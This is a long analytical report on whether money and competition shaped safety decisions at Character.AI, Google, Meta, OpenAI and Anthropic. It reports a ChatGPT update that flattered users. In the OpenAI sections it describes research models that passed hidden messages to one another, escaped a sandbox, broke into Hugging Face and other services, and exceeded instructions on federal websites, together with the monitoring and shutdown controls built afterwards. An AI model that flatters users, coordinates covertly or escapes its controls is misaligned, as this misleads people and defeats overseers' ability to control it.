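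Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs, so the company's own account does not support the conclusion that caution ruined it. Users had complained about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models as well as stricter safeguards, so it is difficult to say how many left because of safety measures.

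The bankruptcy shows how little a judgment-proof company can offer people it may have harmed. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer called Smirks and Pangs has bid just over $32 million for the chatbot, and Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The two sums add up to about 2% of what Google's deal was worth two years earlier. Anyone with an unpaid claim has to compete with the company's other creditors for the money.

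A court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the sale. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) examined the draft contract and found none of them. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer's promise to maintain safety standards is harder to enforce, and the buyer would be taking over a product that has always struggled to make a profit.

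### Google releases a chatbot after all

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting two weeks later, reported by CNBC, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google had more reputation to lose than a small startup and had to move more conservatively. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept when releasing AI products.

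Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had kept from the public. Bloomberg reported that April that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" in an internal discussion, and that Jen Gennai, who managed AI governance, had overruled reviewers who thought it was not ready. Gennai said she had passed their concerns to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

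Google launched Bard with a waiting list, labelled it an experiment and restricted the length of conversations. This staged rollout was more cautious than Character.AI's launch. But Google had gone from no public release to a public release in under four months, even though some of its own reviewers objected.

Competition is a much better explanation than a shortage of money or a new technology, since Google had plenty of cash throughout and Bard came from the same family of models. Google earned about $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, and losing 1% of that would have cost $1.6 billion a year. In the earlier worked example, even a diversified firm with a reputation to protect would skip the tests if the delay cost it more than $100 million.

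ChatGPT may also have reduced the reputational risk, because another faulty chatbot was less of a scandal once millions of people were using one that made mistakes. Google's haste still hurt it. An advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Much of that fall probably came from investors' fear that Microsoft would take Google's customers by adding a chatbot to its own search engine. If so, the fall would have given Google as much reason to move faster as to check its answers.

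Two years later, Google was slow to publish safety information about a much more capable model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a *model card*, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google and other developers had promised governments that they would report publicly on the risks of their models. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. Critics said the card lacked detail, and in August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise.

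Anyone could use the model during those three weeks, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the public's exposure. Because the document was late, outsiders could not check Google's claim about its testing when it mattered most, though the delay does not prove that the tests were late or poor.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

Meta needed a chatbot even less than Google did. Nearly all its revenue came from advertising on its social networks, and it would have survived the failure of all its AI characters. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages written for staff and contractors. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's body, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

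According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Their jobs did not depend on the chatbot, yet they approved a rule that most parents would have rejected.

The document set out what Meta considered acceptable rather than what it preferred, and it does not show how often such conversations took place. They seem to have been possible in practice, since The Wall Street Journal had found months earlier that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors.

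Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. It announced parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version ready.

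Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for minors two months before Meta announced its suspension, even though Character.AI depended on its chatbot and Meta could easily afford to lose young chatbot users. Character.AI was facing lawsuits over two deaths, which made waiting riskier. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms are generally more careful.

Reuters also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had criticised managers for being too cautious with AI companions and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. Meta competes for people's time, and an engaging chatbot could keep them on its apps for longer. Its main business therefore stood to gain from a bolder product, as Google's did after ChatGPT.

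### When reputation restrains a large firm

Google and Meta were most careful when the public could see a failure and blame them for it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and did not fully restore the feature for months. The pictures were embarrassing but did far less harm than a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt themselves. However, anyone could understand them at a glance, whereas few customers would give up Gmail because Google published a model card late.

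Meta's rules were even less visible. Parents could not object to a document they had never seen, and Meta removed the worst passages soon after a journalist asked about them. Meta had just as much reputation to protect the week before, but its reviewers had left the passages in. Publishing such rules, or letting outsiders inspect them, would put public pressure on companies before the harm occurs.

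Google's deal with Character.AI suggests that reputation also restrains a firm less when another company's name is on the product. Disney was more directly exposed because the chatbots used its characters. In 2025, it demanded that Character.AI remove them, saying that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and were damaging its reputation. Character.AI complied. Like PACCAR with Aurora's trucks, Disney was a diversified firm with a lot to lose and little to gain from someone else's product. Google had been in a similar position with its own chatbot until ChatGPT gave it more to lose by waiting.

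## OpenAI: testing time, funding and pauses

OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers had less than a week to evaluate a newer model. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models because it was not sure it could contain them. The company depended on one family of models throughout, so dependence alone cannot explain both the shorter tests and the pauses.

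### How far OpenAI depends on its models

More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and businesses pay to use the models behind it in their own software. Advertising brings in only about 6% of revenue, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes itself as an "increasingly diversified business" and points to its advertising and cybersecurity products. But these businesses all rely on the same models, so a serious fault could hurt them all at once. OpenAI is a single-product firm if we count the whole family of models as the product, though one disappointing version would not close it.

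At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this rate had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's target. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, but OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

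OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Someone familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last about three years at the forecast rate.

The real runway may be shorter because OpenAI has promised huge sums to the companies that supply its computing power. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put these commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Raising money has also become harder. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Most of these figures come from leaks,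 and OpenAI does not publish full accounts.

### What investors asked for

The best-known conditions on OpenAI's funding concerned its legal structure. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. News reports said that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

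Later deals had other conditions. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion, paying as OpenAI put each new gigawatt of computing capacity into use. The companies later replaced that plan with a $30 billion investment. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, including $35 billion that would arrive only after OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI did not name them, but The Information had reported that they might include OpenAI listing on the stock market or achieving artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.

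Unlike SoftBank's contract with Cruise, none of these known conditions required the company to launch a particular product. A payment for reaching artificial general intelligence would come closest, since it would reward faster research. A payment for listing on the stock market would give OpenAI a reason to increase its sales beforehand, which it could do by releasing new models. OpenAI has not published the terms of its late-2026 funding round, so there could be other conditions.

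Investors had demanded the restructuring for their own benefit, but it also gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a chance to strengthen a check on product releases. They could have challenged the restructuring, so OpenAI made several promises to satisfy them. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board also kept the power to halt a release.

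The board committee is the last of several checks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models with dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject these recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. Most of the people who first assess a model therefore work for the company that needs to sell it.

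In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company without rivals would not need this rule, even if it depended heavily on one product.

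### From six months to less than a week

Public figures on OpenAI's testing times come from the company, employees and outside testers, and do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | More than six months | Safety work between the end of training and release, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About one week | Tests for catastrophic risks, by employees' accounts |
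| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Safety evaluations, by testers' accounts |

OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4. One person who tested it later told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

GPT-4o was a faster model that could also handle speech and images. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that its safety team had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests were sufficient but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners,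 and said it had held back some features for further safety work.

The timing suggests that OpenAI was racing Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI announced the model one day before the conference began. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, later cited the short testing period in a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Unlike Character.AI, it has enough money to pay large damages in such a case.

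In reporting on o3, a model built to reason through problems step by step, the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said testing had become less thorough, with too little time to find and reduce risks. Some also objected that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an earlier version of o3 for about three weeks and said it had done its work in a relatively short time. Charnock and colleagues say this is usually too little time to design new tests.

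OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It also said that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released. Its head of safety systems at the time, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The argument about automation is reasonable for tests that already exist. If software can put 10,000 known dangerous questions to a model overnight, testers don't need a month to do it by hand. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, such as those that emerged two months into the testing of GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, though, because the six months included changing the model as well as testing it. OpenAI had also shown o3 to the public in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, so the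 final week was not the only time anyone examined it.

Even with those allowances, the testers' complaints suggest that the time available for testing fell. Competition fits both launches better than a shortage of cash does. OpenAI tested GPT-4o five months before investors tied their money to a restructuring. It released o3 about two weeks after announcing the $40 billion round, when a company that had been hurrying for lack of money should have become more willing to wait. The timing of o3 is weak evidence, though, because only a quarter of the money was due that spring and OpenAI had probably planned the launch earlier. Growing risk cannot explain the change, since more dangerous models should have led OpenAI to test for longer.

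### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT praise and agree with people far too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, many of them for personal advice. OpenAI published an account of the mistake on 2 May.

OpenAI normally scores a model's answers in several ways and trains the model to produce answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the effect of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

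The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests gave good results, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test that measured flattery. Its managers followed the favourable results rather than the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

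OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

More time would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The release gate failed because managers gave more weight to a measure of what customers liked than to a warning from people whose job was to notice problems. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. A company that depends on subscriptions has an obvious reason to value daily use, but so does Meta, which depends on advertising.

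OpenAI withdrew the update much faster than Cruise took its cars off the road, but its decision was also much easier. OpenAI could restore the previous week's model and lose hardly any revenue, while Cruise had no earlier version without the fault. A single-product firm may therefore readily withdraw one version of its product and still resist withdrawing the product itself.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics were good. It also planned to test for flattery and to let some users try updates early. These changes addressed the cause that OpenAI had identified, but managers would still make the decision, and to block a launch they would have to disappoint customers based on an impression.

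### Models that broke out

The events that led to the pauses began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Copies of a research model used a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, and that OpenAI staff later said the agents had been collaborating through the hidden messages for months.

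OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. It described its longer response in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor more of its training, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Forlini notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

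OpenAI had a second reason to pause. On 7 August, it decided that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

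OpenAI began to release the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September (TickerTrends, 2026, *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*), less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had added safeguards in the meantime, but had little time to test them on the first model it had rated Critical. TickerTrends, which sells revenue estimates, calculates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 13% in the four weeks around the launch. The August pause slowed later models more than it slowed the one that was nearly ready to sell.

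On 20 September, a model in training found another way out while working on a search task. It used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The public learned about the pause several days after it began. Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, just after OpenAI had disclosed that, in other incidents, its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites.

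At the end of that month, OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its new head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried that it would do things nobody had authorised. The delay is better evidence of caution than a pause in training, because customers would have paid for the model straight away.

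### Why OpenAI stopped

Growing risk is the most direct explanation for the pauses. Both followed specific events in which OpenAI's models got past its controls, and the company had already written down what it would do if a model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI paused some of its work in August, although competition gave it a reason not to. A few days earlier, Anthropic, its closest rival, had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September, Altman was talking to staff about a pause that rivals would join, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

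Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left by then, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused. An AI developer depends on a few hundred people whom rivals would gladly hire, so losing their trust can harm it as much as losing customers.

A shortage of computing power could also make a pause easier to accept. In September, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Pausing training might have freed some chips, but there is no evidence that OpenAI gave them to customers. The shortage came after Astra's launch, so it cannot explain what the company did in July and August.

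OpenAI's dependence on a single product probably made it more cautious here. Another break-in might have brought new laws, large lawsuits and the end of its plan to list its shares in 2027, and the company has no other business to fall back on. It also had enough money to last for years, so a two-week pause hardly changed its risk of running out. Evans and Gilpatric's model predicts that a company in this position will take more care than one close to bankruptcy. Aurora's delays fit the same prediction, although OpenAI also had to contend with close rivals.

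Investors also sometimes oppose a launch. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT after employees, advisers and investors objected. One adviser had warned that it could become a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). Competition gave OpenAI another reason to shelve the risky feature, because Anthropic and Google were gaining on it and it wanted to concentrate on its main products.

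The reports of flat revenue and a stalled funding round came out after the pauses. If money affects OpenAI's caution, its behaviour in 2027 should show this more clearly than its behaviour in 2026, especially if it has to choose between delaying a model and meeting a sales target just before its listing. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed that model's poor reception for the lack of growth. Executives who agree might spend longer making the next model pleasant to use, but that wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

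### New reviews and the people who run them

OpenAI now divides its work on a model into three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. It described the system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring the model and keeping it off the internet. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. If the evidence of safety is too weak, the company can stop training or cancel a release.

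The gate between research and staff use matters because a model can do harm long before customers see it, as Hugging Face discovered. A company that measured only the time between the end of training and launch would have missed this danger.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Aurora uses for its trucks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers did not expect. Aurora has less of this problem because it can list most of the ways a truck might fail.

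In August, OpenAI said its teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. In the incident on 20 September, the monitoring system detected the model's messages within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this alert, the company exceeded its limit by two hours within five weeks of announcing it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

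Outsiders may eventually be able to check such things. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR, that would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Unlike the company's own reviewers, the assessors do not depend on OpenAI's sales for their jobs, but OpenAI decides what they may see.

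### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 2 October, the day after OpenAI resumed training, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the first reports that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing sensitive information, some of it with an outside safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

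The researchers give a different account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody had told him exactly what he did wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

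Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it in the November pilot, which counts against the idea that it wanted to exclude METR. But the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, this did harm regardless of who was at fault. The new reviews rely on engineers to raise concerns, and engineers who have seen three colleagues dismissed may hesitate to tell an outside evaluator about a problem.

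Dependence on one product need not explain the dispute. In 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, and accused her of taking confidential documents out of the company. She had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job after a dispute over a paper about the risks of language models. Google had plenty of other income, and ChatGPT would not be released for almost two years.

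## Anthropic: a one-product company that held back a model

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, earns nearly all its money from one family of models, Claude. In February 2026, it withdrew a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Six weeks later, it kept its most capable model from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic had plenty of cash both times, so the risk of running out of money doesn't explain either decision.

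### Cash and computing contracts

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and had to disclose its finances beforehand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About 80% of that came from businesses that pay based on how much they use Claude. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

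According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, although more cash came in than went out. The loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had become more valuable.

| Anthropic's position before it listed its shares | Amount |
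|---|---|
| Cash on hand | $131 billion |
| Cash flow, first half of 2026 | +$3.9 billion |
| Future revenue under signed contracts, June 2026 | About $10.8 billion |
| Promised purchases of cloud computing | At least $475 billion |
| The same, with leases of computing chips | Up to $750 billion |

Anthropic owes much of the cloud money whether or not anyone uses the capacity. If the $475 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $47.5 billion a year, and its cash would cover almost three years of payments even if it earned nothing.

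Anthropic is in a very different position from a company with ten weeks of runway. It could easily survive a three-month delay to one model, but perhaps not several years of losing customers to a rival. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It therefore has reason both to test a dangerous model for longer and to avoid ever falling far behind.

### What the prospectus says about risk

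*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to prevent shareholders from later suing them for hiding something, so the warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves.

Anthropic says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The company was expected at the time to be worth about $1.5 trillion, yet by its own account it could be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages) in the worst accidents. If insurers cannot cover the full loss either, Trout's proposal to make developers insure against catastrophes would reduce this problem without removing it.

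Anthropic also depends on Claude to write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research. Aurora does not depend on its trucks in this way. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that coding and research. It also says its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure misalignment. If so, an extra month of testing could become less informative as the models became more dangerous.

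Anthropic most clearly gave up income in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, it refused to make its models available for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

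Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or consider other suppliers. The dispute may also have attracted customers, since Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the product, not how long Anthropic tested it.

Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus understates both the danger of the technology and how much Anthropic would sacrifice to make it safer. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding to investors as much like a normal business as possible. Investors who buy shares on that basis may be surprised if Anthropic ever gives up a lot of revenue for safety.

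### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. This status protects directors from some investor lawsuits, but it doesn't require them to choose safety, so much depends on who picks the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides that choice between the seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

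| Group | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Employees can block its choice for one seat |
| Co-founders | Hold 50.1% of general votes, which is enough to elect the other three directors | If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in line with the public's |
| Public shareholders | Hold the other 49.9% | The founders can always outvote them |
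| Amazon, Google and other partners | Own shares that normally carry no votes | None on their power as suppliers |

The founders' voting power comes from a single share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this power lapses once the group that owns the share has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly.

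The trust is less powerful than its four seats suggest. When it appoints one of those directors, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. The founders already choose three directors, so with the employees' support they could prevent the trust from choosing a majority of the board. Employees may be more cautious than the founders, but many also own shares that gain value when Claude sells well.

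The trust also got its majority late. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, points out that Anthropic announced it only on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause and decided to restrict its new model. The majority did not last. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's seats was empty by early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

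Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust, according to a paper described by Fortune (2026). But loops could not find this power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The new structure should protect Anthropic from investors who want a faster launch, at least in a shareholder vote. Those investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make employees' pay worth less and raising money more expensive, as at Aurora. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the listing price of $83, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Suppliers have a different kind of influence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI are due at least $389.9 billion of the money Anthropic has promised to spend on computing, and some of them sell competing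 models.

It remains unclear who would stop a dangerous launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that managers must defer to the board on releasing a model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped pick the first trustees.

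Anthropic's founders, like the managers of cash-rich one-drug companies, have little need to persuade outside investors, so the company's caution depends heavily on the founders' judgement.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

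Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay five times the price of its best public model.

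The restriction had no visible effect on sales. Sacra, an investor research site, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when Mythos Preview was off the market. Revenue might have grown even faster with a general release, but Anthropic could keep selling its other Claude models, as OpenAI could when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer such an expensive model to everyone. If so, it gave up less than it seemed to, because a full release in April was never realistic.

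On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so the customer still gets an answer. This probably loses fewer sales than a refusal would. But dangerous requests are hard to identify, because security researchers often ask the same questions as attackers.

Anthropic confidentially filed for its share listing eight days before the launch. There is no public evidence that the listing determined the launch date, though a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on sale. Anthropic also had two months before the launch to develop the safeguards and hear from its partners.

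### Were the claims exaggerated?

Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims in April, because the company could not safely describe unrepaired flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real attack would be harder.

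In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. AISLE, a security company, had reported that much smaller models could spot some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. That test left out the hard work of deciding where to look in millions of lines of code, and AISLE sells a competing approach.

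Epoch AI's finding supports Anthropic's main reason for the restriction, because attackers need to exploit a flaw as well as find it. It also suggests that the restriction could have gained time until around November, when other developers would have reached the same level if they had stayed on the earlier trend.

Other critics saw the restriction as marketing. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its product. Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival, but the accusation is plausible. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, and the programme gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to the model months before Anthropic tried to sell shares.

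Anthropic could have been sincere and still have profited. Its reputation for safety is part of what it sells to businesses, so it might lose more customers after a disaster involving Claude than a less cautious rival would after a similar one. This is an example of the survival motive in a company with plenty of cash, and it supports the theory that such a company will take more care. The support is modest, though, because Anthropic may have given up very little by waiting.

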